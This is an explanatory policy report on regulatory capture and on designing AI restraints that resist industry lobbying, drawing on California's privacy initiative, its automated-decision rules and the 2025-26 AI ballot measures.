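# Designing AI restraint that survives industry lobbying: what has worked in other sectors

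## How industry weakens a restraint, and five ways to prevent it

A restraint on artificial intelligence is a legal limit on developing or releasing AI systems. Some restraints only set conditions for release, such as a safety test, while the most severe would halt development. Governments have long placed comparable limits on medicines, banks, food additives and tobacco, and the regulated companies kept opposing those limits after they became law. They argued over the detailed rules, lobbied over the regulator's budget, hired its officials and pressed for repeal. AI developers have the same reasons to do so, and anyone who drafts a restraint on them has to plan for continued opposition after it passes.

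Scholars call it regulatory capture when these efforts succeed and the regulated industry steers a rule or regulator away from the public's interest and toward its own.

### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no private firm has, and an industry can profit from it by asking for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans at least 5 billion dollars a year. That was about 25 dollars for each of roughly 200 million people, too little to make it worth studying oil policy, let alone changing a vote over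 it. Refiners, however, had every reason to study it. A legislator who turned down ten such industries would get little thanks from the public, and all ten would fund campaigns for a more obliging successor.

Stigler believed that a direct and informed vote would have rejected the oil quotas. But citizens cannot vote on every policy, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, who overlook small losses to many people. In a chapter on the theory, the legal scholar Coglianese points out that voters who know little about a policy also cannot punish the politicians behind it.

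Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis. In one of his better examples, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if the trucks served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. He admitted that his statistics on which occupations won licensing laws were weak. He also inferred a law's purpose from its effects, presuming that whoever gained from a regulation was behind it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) takes up the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will always find some.

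Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three kinds of evidence before anyone speaks of capture: an account of what the public interest required, stated clearly enough to be proved wrong; a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's; and intentional action by the industry, strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, that a search of the record found no sign of improper influence by the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision.

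The hard part of this test is identifying the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one workable measure, which is the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A gap between the enacted text of an AI restraint and its application would then be a sign of capture. The measure fails if industry shaped the text, and it can't show whether a repeal reflects capture, because repeal changes the text itself. Carpenter and Moss accept that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters can approve or punish it. Protecting a restraint from repeal is therefore difficult to get right, because a safeguard that blocks a lobbying campaign may also block a public that has changed its mind.

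Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when a regulation's benefits still exceed its costs and the damage from capture combined. The public is then better off keeping the regulation and repairing it. Repeal or complete replacement makes sense when capture is strong, meaning that the regulation does more harm than good. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

Industry influence can produce too much regulation as well as too little, and Stigler's favorite cases were of too much. By his account, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The theory is named for the illegal liquor sellers and preachers who both gained from bans on alcohol sales. On this view, safety advocates supply the moral case for strict rules,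 and large developers support the rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, likewise expects laws written for a particular technology to entrench the biggest firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, educators, health care and media companies, might steer a central AI regulator to protect that income.

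These arguments rest on incentives, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard they establish only a motive. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture, is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Still, a restraint that only the largest developers could afford to meet would deserve suspicion, particularly if those developers had asked for it.

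### Four points of attack

Industry can weaken a restraint at four stages. The first is enactment, when companies can stop a bill or narrow it before the vote. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed a new super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit, with tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the AI industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) includes this example and many others.

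After a law passes, officials turn its general duties into detailed rules, which gives companies a second chance to weaken it. Industry helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional.

Companies can also target the regulator's budget and staff instead of the rules. A legislature may underfund an agency without changing the law it enforces, and firms may hire the people who know that law best. Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral.

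Finally, a restraint can be repealed or overridden. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the US executive order on AI safety that a new administration revoked and replaced with a deregulatory one. Override is usually by preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Carpenter and Moss describe preemption as a favorite tool of deregulation in the early 2000s, when federal banking agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks.

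None of the four AI examples passes the three-part test as it stands. For instance, a newly elected president revoked the executive order, and showing that industry caused this would require evidence of who asked for what, and when.

### What researchers have recorded in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the earlier of two studies of capture in AI policy, drew on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry influenced US policy on general-purpose AI. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers take up. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named academic capture (influence over university research), and nine named information management (control over what officials get to know). Seven mentioned the news media, and seven mentioned the deference that officials may show to people of high status. The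 experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some policy goals too heavily over others.

The interviews predate the industry's super PAC money of 2025. They record what well-informed people believed about the channels of influence, but don't show how much any channel changed a law. Still, the most common answer concerned the period before a bill exists, when a protective clause in a statute can do nothing.

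For the study by Birhane and colleagues, seven experts met weekly for ten months, gathered news articles on AI regulation and sorted what they found into 27 mechanisms of capture under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. The team then applied the list to 100 articles, with 25 drawn at random from the experts' collection and 75 from Reuters coverage in the months around the final EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people labelled each article separately and settled their differences by discussion.

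They counted 249 instances. Efforts to shape public debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Disregard of existing laws appeared in 17 percent of the articles, and contentious interpretations of those laws appeared in 14 percent. Nearly half of the articles contained a stock argument against regulation, most often that it stifles innovation or is red tape.

These counts describe press coverage and depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' own articles but in only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for 44, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Some of their mechanisms also use the term "capture" too broadly, since a company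 that breaks a privacy law does not influence the regulator by doing so. The list is most useful to someone drafting a law, who can check which methods the draft leaves open.

Public comments on proposed rules look like a weaker channel for industry influence than critics have suspected. US agencies must generally invite these comments, and the worry has been that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues therefore doubt that companies capture regulators through comments alone. Their data leave out private meetings and the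 final rules, however, and they note older research in which businesses had outsized influence on the rules that agencies adopted.

### Five devices

Lawmakers and campaigners in other fields have tried several ways of closing these points of attack in advance.

A ballot initiative lets citizens bypass the legislature by collecting signatures to put a proposed law to a popular vote. It can help get a restraint enacted, and can also help protect it from repeal if it includes a one-way amendment rule, which lets the legislature change the law only in ways that further its purpose. Stigler's remark about oil quotas supports this approach, but he had an informed vote in mind, and industry can pay for a great deal of advertising.

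Independent funding protects the regulator's budget. Most US agencies depend on appropriations, which is money the legislature votes to give them each year. A regulator can instead get its money from user fees, which it charges the firms it regulates, or from other income that doesn't require a yearly vote.

A statutory trigger is a condition written into law that, once met, obliges the regulator to act. It is meant to limit industry influence over rule-writing and the decisions that follow. It removes the regulator's discretion over whether and how to act, so companies have less to argue about.

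Cooling-off periods bar officials from lobbying or working for the industry they regulated for a set time after they leave office. This slows the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The underlying problem is officials' incentives. Stigler thought that preaching to railroad commissioners was useless, and that reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the railroads.

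International commitments are meant to make a restraint harder to repeal or override, because a government that abandons it also breaks a promise to other governments. They may also weaken a familiar argument for repeal, that foreign competitors will pull ahead. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests that basic alignment among the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from seeking out jurisdictions with lax rules.

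### Why more decision points can help

Several of these devices work by increasing the number of decisions that industry has to win. Suppose a firm would gain 500 million dollars from weakening a rule and has a 40 percent chance of persuading the one official who decides. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 500 million, or 200 million dollars, so a lobbying campaign that costs 50 million dollars would be well worth it. Now suppose three bodies must all agree to the change, and the firm has an independent 40 percent chance with each. Its chance of winning all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, and its expected gain falls to 32 million dollars, which is less than the campaign costs.

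*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) makes a formal case for dividing power. In the model, splitting tasks and information among several self-interested regulators makes it harder for each to strike a harmful bargain with the firm.

This calculation assumes that the three bodies decide independently. If one person controls all three, for example a president who can dismiss their heads, the firm needs to persuade only that person. Its chance goes back to 40 percent and its expected gain to 200 million dollars, however many signatures the law requires. Partial dependence gives a result in between. If winning at the first body raised the firm's chance at each of the others to 80 percent, it would win all three about 26 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 128 million dollars.

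Another difficulty is that even a well-meaning regulator may know too little to write good rules for a field as complex as finance. Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on this problem. Dividing the work among several agencies could leave each of them more dependent on industry for information, and this could plainly happen in AI. If that dependence raised the firm's chance at each body to 70 percent, its expected gain would return to about 170 million dollars.

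Industry may need to win at only one of the four points of attack. A firm with an independent 40 percent chance at each would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time. Closing one point completely would only lower that to 78 percent. A single device may therefore be sound and yet make little difference, because the firm shifts its effort to the other points.

### How to tell whether a device worked

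Four questions apply to any case in any industry. Did the design face an organized attack? Did the restraint survive? Did it change what companies did? What would have happened otherwise?

If nobody has tried to weaken a law, we can't tell how well it would resist the attempt. Survival also proves little by itself, because an industry may be content to keep a restraint that has little effect, so the test has to include conduct. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records one man's prediction and does not prove that the railroads captured the commission.

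The last question is the hardest to answer. Companies may have changed their behavior for other reasons, and a restraint may have survived because its opponents were weak or the public was watching. Researchers can rarely assign laws at random, as they would a drug in a trial. Usually they can at best compare the case with a similar law, place or period that lacked the device, and their conclusion can be no more reliable than that comparison.

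## California's privacy law: a ballot initiative that created its own regulator

California's consumer privacy law began in 2018 as an ordinary statute, which the legislature could weaken whenever it had the votes. In 2020 voters passed an initiative that rewrote the law, blocked most ways of weakening it and set up an agency to enforce it. This allows a rough comparison of the law with and without that protection. The agency's later rules on automated decisions also tested the design on a subject close to AI regulation.

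### From a withdrawn initiative to Proposition 24

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, qualified a privacy initiative for the state ballot with more than 629,000 signatures. He withdrew it in exchange for the legislature passing the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act gave people the right to learn what information a business had collected about them, to have it deleted and to forbid its sale.

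The threat of a popular vote had been enough to get a law enacted, but because the legislature passed it, the law lacked the protection California gives to laws that voters pass. In 2019, before the law took effect, the legislature considered many bills to amend it. Some would have "significantly weakened it", according to the findings of *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, the measure that Mactaggart then put to voters as Proposition 24. Those findings come from the measure's sponsors and don't identify the bills, but they explain why the second initiative dealt so carefully with amendment.

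Voters passed Proposition 24 in November 2020. It added rights, such as the right to correct inaccurate information, and ended the 30-day period in which a company could avoid a penalty by fixing a violation. In one respect it was more lenient than the 2018 law, which had covered any business that handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year. The initiative raised that threshold to 100,000 and stopped counting devices. According to the analysis that the California Secretary of State published for voters, the law would likely cover fewer businesses as a result.

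### How the text protects the law

Under Article II of California's constitution, as reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, the legislature may amend or repeal an initiative statute only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits changes without it. If an initiative has no clause on amendment, even correcting a drafting error has to wait for an election. According to Micheli's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures*, most sponsors who let the legislature make changes require more than a simple majority, usually two-thirds, and require that the amendment fit the measure's purposes.

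The legislature can amend Proposition 24 with only a simple majority of each house and the governor's signature. But an amendment must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the act, and the section on purpose rules out amendments that compromise or weaken consumer privacy. This one-way amendment rule lets legislators add to people's privacy rights, but they need voters' approval to take any away, however large their majority.

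The rule also protects the parts of the 2018 statute that the initiative reprinted unchanged. Proposition 24 overrode any conflicting legislation enacted after January 1, 2020, ten months before the vote, so opponents gained nothing by rushing a weaker law through the legislature during the campaign. If state officials fail to defend the act's constitutionality in court, any other state agency may do so.

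However, the purpose section calls for stronger consumer privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", and a company's lawyers could argue that a modest exemption fits that description. Someone would then have to sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the amendment furthered the act's purpose.

Proposition 24 guaranteed funding for the new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy. The agency was given 5 million dollars for its first fiscal year and 10 million for every year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. Without the adjustment, 3 percent annual inflation would reduce the value of the 10 million by about a quarter in ten years. Because the initiative itself makes the appropriation, the one-way rule would apply to any attempt by the legislature to cut it. The money comes from the state's General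 Fund, while fines go into a separate fund, so the agency has no financial reason to punish more or fewer companies.

The 10 million dollars is a minimum. The legislature is supposed to add whatever else the agency needs, and the Secretary of State's analysis warned voters that the actual workload might cost more. Industry can still lobby over that additional money.

A five-member board runs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, while the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. No official picks a majority, so a company that had won over the governor would still need a third vote. But members serve "at the pleasure of their appointing authority", so whoever appointed them can dismiss them at any time. The act forbids members to take instructions from anyone but does not protect them if they refuse.

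For one year after leaving the agency's board, a member may not work for a business that faced an enforcement action under the law during the member's term or in the five years before it. For two years, a former member may not represent anyone for pay in a matter before the agency. A company that has never faced enforcement can still hire a member the day after they leave, and so can a trade association. Neither ban covers the staff who draft the rules.

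The initiative ordered the agency to write those rules but gave little detail about their content. It required regulations on people's rights to get information about, and opt out of, a business's use of "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling", but left the agency to define that term. It also required businesses whose data processing posed significant risks to submit risk assessments, with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. Final regulations were due by July 1, 2022, but the board adopted its rules on automated decisions and risk assessments three years late.

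### The fight over automated decisions

The early drafts would have required businesses to assess their privacy risks, carry out yearly cybersecurity audits and give people more control over how automated systems used their data. Businesses would also have needed a risk assessment before using behavioral advertising, which Google and Meta both use to target people based on profiles of their online activity.

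Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said in 2024 that before the agency held listening sessions around the state, businesses and their associations had written 90 percent of the comments on the draft rules (Jefferson Public Radio, *California regulator weakens AI rules*). The figure doesn't show who persuaded the board. Tran and colleagues doubted that comments alone could capture an agency, and in California the stronger pressure came through elected officials.

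On February 19, 2025, 18 of the state's 120 legislators wrote to the board about its regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). In *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), they argued that Proposition 24 did not include AI and that the agency had no authority to regulate it. They put the package's first-year cost at $3.5 billion and the initial job losses at 98,000. Agency staff later estimated a first-year cost of $834 million for the rules as they stood before the final cuts, though the two estimates may not cover the same requirements.

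The California Chamber of Commerce drafted a letter opposing the privacy agency's AI rule, which state lawmakers signed on the legislature's letterhead. The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed to reporters that the Chamber had drafted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it was involved. A coalition of business groups representing companies such as Meta had also urged lawmakers to press the agency.

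In early April the board made large cuts to the rules, narrowing key definitions and dropping requirements that would have restricted the use of personal data for targeted advertising and for training AI. Mactaggart, by then a board member, said that if the rules passed "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties", as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). He feared that lawsuits would overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork, or that companies would ask Congress to override the state's law. Proposition 24 does little to protect the agency from such lawsuits, because its legal defense clause covers challenges to the act's constitutionality but not suits against the agency's regulations.

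Supporters of the rules organized too. In *CCPA Open Letter*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in mid-April 2025, a coalition of nearly 30 unions and privacy and digital rights groups asked the agency to proceed as voters had directed. Governor Gavin Newsom took the other side about a week later, writing to the board that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate" and that his office had been raising its concerns with agency staff for a year. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* called the letter unusual.

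The board voted unanimously in May for a still narrower draft. It no longer covered behavioral advertising or used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Agency staff estimated that the first-year cost to business would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that nine in ten of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

On July 24, 2025, the board voted 5-0 to adopt the final rules, with few further changes. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, people may opt out only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. For example, if a landlord uses software to score applicants, the opt-out applies when a clerk simply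 approves whatever the software recommends, but not when a manager who understands the score studies each applicant's file and can overrule it.

Critics of the May draft had warned that employers could avoid the rules by describing a tool as advisory. The three conditions make that harder, but the agency would still have to find out how carefully a reviewer looked at each case.

Neither side was happy with the result. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) said the rules were "primed to cause significant harm" to the economy and complained that the board had ignored suggestions from the governor and legislators. These complaints are weak evidence against the idea that industry wrote the final text, because a lobby can get most of what it wants and still complain about the rest.

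### Capture, or a return to the mandate

Privacy advocates saw the retreat as capture. After the final vote, EPIC's *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better* accused the governor and the agency of cowering to the technology companies. An earlier *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking*, published by EPIC, had said that each draft conceded more to business and that the agency had adopted none of the coalition's January recommendations. Soltani and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, had also left in the months before the May vote. Observers considered both pro-consumer. Jefferson Public Radio reported the departures but gave no evidence that industry caused either.

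The governor and Mactaggart thought the agency was returning to its proper job. According to an opponent's account, Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, Mactaggart had argued before the public campaign began that the board was exceeding the statute and burdening business too much. His position still complicates the capture theory, because he had sponsored the law, had no obvious reason to help the companies it regulates, and wanted narrower rules before the governor or the legislators wrote.

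The statute supports each side on different points. The legislators' claim that Proposition 24 does not cover AI is weak, because it requires rules on automated decision-making and profiling, and many of the systems that do these things use AI. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California told KQED that the agency's authority was "really broad". The argument against regulating advertising and AI training under that provision is stronger, since choosing an advertisement is not plainly a "decision" of the kind the measure was meant to cover. People kept their separate right to stop businesses from sharing their data for advertising across websites.

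The final rules seem to depart furthest from the statute on risk assessments. The statute aims to restrict or prohibit processing that does more harm than good. EPIC's litigation director, John Davisson, told the board that its rules had been "hollowed out in troubling ways" and failed to meet that goal.

Mactaggart's opinion about the limits of the statute deserves attention, but voters approved the text, not its sponsor's later reading of it. His fear of lawsuits is a separate matter, because a legal rule can still cost more to defend than a small agency can afford. If the agency drops a rule for that reason, the companies that threatened to sue have influenced the outcome.

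By Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, there is unusually good evidence that industry acted deliberately, and the rules clearly moved in the direction industry wanted. It is harder to show that most of the cuts moved the rules away from the public interest as the statute defines it, because the statute left the main definitions open. It is also unclear how much of the change industry caused, since Newsom was an elected governor who may have believed what he wrote.

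If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, in which the public is still better off with the rules than without them. The agency estimated that the final rules would cost 4.8 billion dollars over ten years and bring 282 billion in benefits, largely because it expected the audits and risk assessments to reduce crime. The trade group TechNet called the benefits overblown, but even a fiftieth of them would exceed the estimated costs.

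The one-way amendment rule didn't help in this fight because it restrains the legislature from changing the act, and the act didn't change. The board could freely cut a draft regulation, which has no legal force. The 18 legislators could not have narrowed the agency's powers by statute without inviting a lawsuit, but they could apply pressure by signing a letter. Separate appointments didn't help much either. The governor and the two legislative appointers chose four of the five members and could dismiss them, and the governor and members of the legislature pressed the board in the same direction.

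Proposition 24 could have protected rule-writing better by defining automated decision-making in the statute. Under the one-way rule, the legislature could later have broadened that definition by a simple majority, while narrowing it would have taken a popular vote. But a bad definition from 2020 would have been just as hard to narrow as a good one. Protecting board members from dismissal would have avoided that problem and might have made them more willing to resist a governor.

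### Amendment, enforcement and preemption in 2026

The best evidence that the one-way rule works comes from comparing two laws in the 2026 legislative session. Lawyers had begun to use a separate wiretapping statute, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, against websites that track visitors. The legislature had passed that statute without a one-way rule. Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed Senate Bill 690, which took away people's right to sue under the parts of the statute on tracking devices and left enforcement to the attorney general. In *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, Ortiz (2026) reports that the bill's opponents also expected it to end pending cases against large technology companies. The bill's author, Senator Anna Caballero, had signed the 2025 letter to the privacy agency.

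The bill became law. In the same session, the legislature strengthened the consumer privacy law with Senate Bill 923, which extended the right to deletion to data about a person that a business gets from other sources. The right had previously covered only data that the business collected directly from that person. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes both changes.

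The same legislature thus weakened the wiretapping law, which had no one-way rule, and strengthened the consumer privacy law, which had one. This is what we'd expect if the rule works, but two laws are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The wiretapping law had exposed small firms to lawsuits they could hardly afford. Ortiz describes a family solar company that faced a claim for more than $35,000. Those firms were far more sympathetic witnesses than Meta would have been, and the consumer privacy law had not given them a similar grievance.

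A one-way rule also can't force the legislature or governor to strengthen the law. In September 2026 Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1542, which would have amended the privacy law to ban the sale of sensitive data, such as location and biometric data. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes his objection that a categorical ban was "a step too far".

There has been no known attempt to take away the agency's guaranteed money, so that protection has had no comparable test. But the agency has used its powers. In November 2026 it fined the car rental company Hertz 1.55 million dollars, alleging among other things that Hertz had ignored browser signals telling websites not to sell a visitor's data. Hertz must now test its opt-out systems every quarter. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) also lists fines of 2.975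 million dollars for FedEx, 1.35 million for the retailer Tractor Supply and 1.1 million for the ticketing company PlayOn, as well as 17 actions against data brokers. The clothing company Filson had to stop sharing customers' data with advertising firms until it could certify that it complied.

These cases show that the law changes what some companies do. They mostly concern rights written into the statute itself, and they provide little evidence about the rules on automated decisions, which companies do not have to follow until 2027. The fines are also small for companies the size of Hertz or FedEx, and none of the actions on the agency's list is against Google, Meta or Amazon.

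The attorney general can also enforce the law, so a company that had won over the agency would still face a second enforcer. In October 2026 the California Attorney General's Office announced a $1.8 million settlement with the ride-hailing company Lyft in *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Earlier that year, the office and the agency had worked together on a case that cost General Motors $12.75 million.

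Congress could undo all of this. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would replace nearly two dozen state privacy laws with a national standard. The agency told the responsible committee that the bill would eliminate Californians' existing rights and end the agency's enforcement powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes 'Weaker' Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). California's voters can forbid their legislature to weaken the law, but they can't forbid Congress to do so, and under its savings clause, Proposition 24 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

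## AI on the ballot, 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 several Californians filed ballot initiatives to do for AI what Proposition 24 had done for privacy, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed one of its own. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) describes all five. By the end of February 2026, the sponsors of four had abandoned or shelved them.

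### What it takes to reach the ballot

To put a new statute on California's ballot, sponsors need signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 546,651 for 2026. A constitutional amendment needs 8 percent, or 874,641. All five AI measures were statutes. OpenAI and a children's group later merged their proposals, and *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26030* (Hackeling, 2026), the official notice to county election offices, lists the merged measure as a statute that needed 546,651 signatures. News reports confused the two types of measure. CalMatters called the merged measure a constitutional amendment and gave the higher figure, and State Senator Steve Padilla objected to it partly because he thought it would alter the constitution.

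An initiative statute can allow the legislature to amend it, but only another popular vote can change a constitutional provision.

Signatures are expensive because most campaigns pay people to collect them. Ballotpedia puts the average cost in California in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that price, qualifying a statute for the ballot costs about $8.2 million, and a constitutional amendment about $13.2 million. According to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), sponsors have submitted 2,152 initiatives since 1911. Of these, 19 percent reached the ballot and voters passed 35 percent of those, so about one in fifteen became law.

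### A children's safety measure and its rival

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that did not meet basic safety requirements. A companion chatbot is AI software that simulates a humanlike relationship. Common Sense Media, the children's online safety nonprofit that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on industry pressure in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*. That is the losing side's explanation, but KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed the bill.

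Nine days after the veto, the group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed an initiative that would have banned companies from distributing AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk" to children, including certain companion chatbots, according to the official summary in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025). Families could have sued over actual harm. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* puts the damages at $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages if greater.

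On December 5 the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a competing measure on behalf of OpenAI. It mostly repeated a chatbot law that Newsom had signed in October. That law required companies to tell users they were talking to a machine and to have a protocol for users who expressed suicidal thoughts.

Each measure contained a clause voiding the other if both passed and the other got fewer votes. If 58 percent of voters had approved Steyer's measure and 60 percent had approved OpenAI's, both would have passed, but only OpenAI's would have taken effect. A company can therefore defeat a popular restraint without persuading anyone to vote no, if its own milder version gets slightly more votes. Critics told CalMatters that OpenAI filed its measure for this purpose.

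### What the merger dropped

OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on January 9, 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said he would use whatever strategy got protections into law. Common Sense Media (2026) described the measure as its own work, supported by OpenAI, although the text was submitted to the attorney general as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative.

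The joint version required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. It also banned advertising targeted at children. But it dropped the ban on the riskiest chatbots for minors. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that it also replaced families' lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general.

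Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required companies to assess and reduce "child safety risks", defined as foreseeable risks of "severe harm". Severe harm meant significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so if a chatbot left a 13-year-old severely depressed but physically unhurt, that would not have counted. The penalty for failing to maintain a required safeguard would have been at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. Full audit reports would have stayed confidential.

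LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, warned lawmakers in a letter that the definition ignored emotional distress and would shield companies from liability. The definition did ignore emotional distress, but other clauses required companies to take reasonable steps against emotional dependence, encouragement of eating disorders and sexually explicit content. On liability, the measure preserved a child's right to sue individually for actual harm under other state laws. It also gave the attorney general sole authority to enforce the new duties and barred unfair competition claims based on breaches of those duties.

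CITED's director, John Bennett, was most worried about how the measure could be changed later. The legislature could have amended it only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. Proposition 24 has a similar purpose test but requires only a simple majority. Under the joint measure, 27 of the 80 Assembly members could have blocked a stronger rule for children. The two-thirds requirement came from OpenAI's first version, while Steyer's original required only a simple majority.

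| | Steyer's original | Joint measure | Law passed in 2026 (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Ban on products of "unacceptable risk" | Safeguards and parental controls | Safeguards, with time limits and other defaults that only a parent can change |
| Who can sue over the new duties | Families, for actual harm | Attorney general only | Families, for specified violations |
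| Later amendment by the legislature | Simple majority | Two-thirds, and only to further the purposes | Simple majority, in either direction |

### Who could withdraw it

California lets proponents use an initiative as a bargaining tool. Under *Section 9604* of the California Elections Code (2025), competing interests may negotiate over legislation on the same subject, and the proponents may withdraw their measure as a result. The Secretary of State allows withdrawal until the measure officially qualifies. Mactaggart withdrew his privacy initiative in 2018 in exchange for a statute.

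The power to withdraw a measure belongs to its proponent, and the only proponent named in Hackeling's memorandum was Hiltachk, who had filed for OpenAI. Common Sense Media had written much of the text and lent it credibility but had no legal right to withdraw it or prevent its withdrawal. Unless the two organizations had a private agreement about this, Steyer had given up a measure he controlled for one that OpenAI controlled.

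Supporters could begin gathering signatures for the initiative on February 10, 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026). Two days later, the children's group Fairplay and the youth-led AI policy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with it. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids," they said in a statement published by Fairplay (2026).

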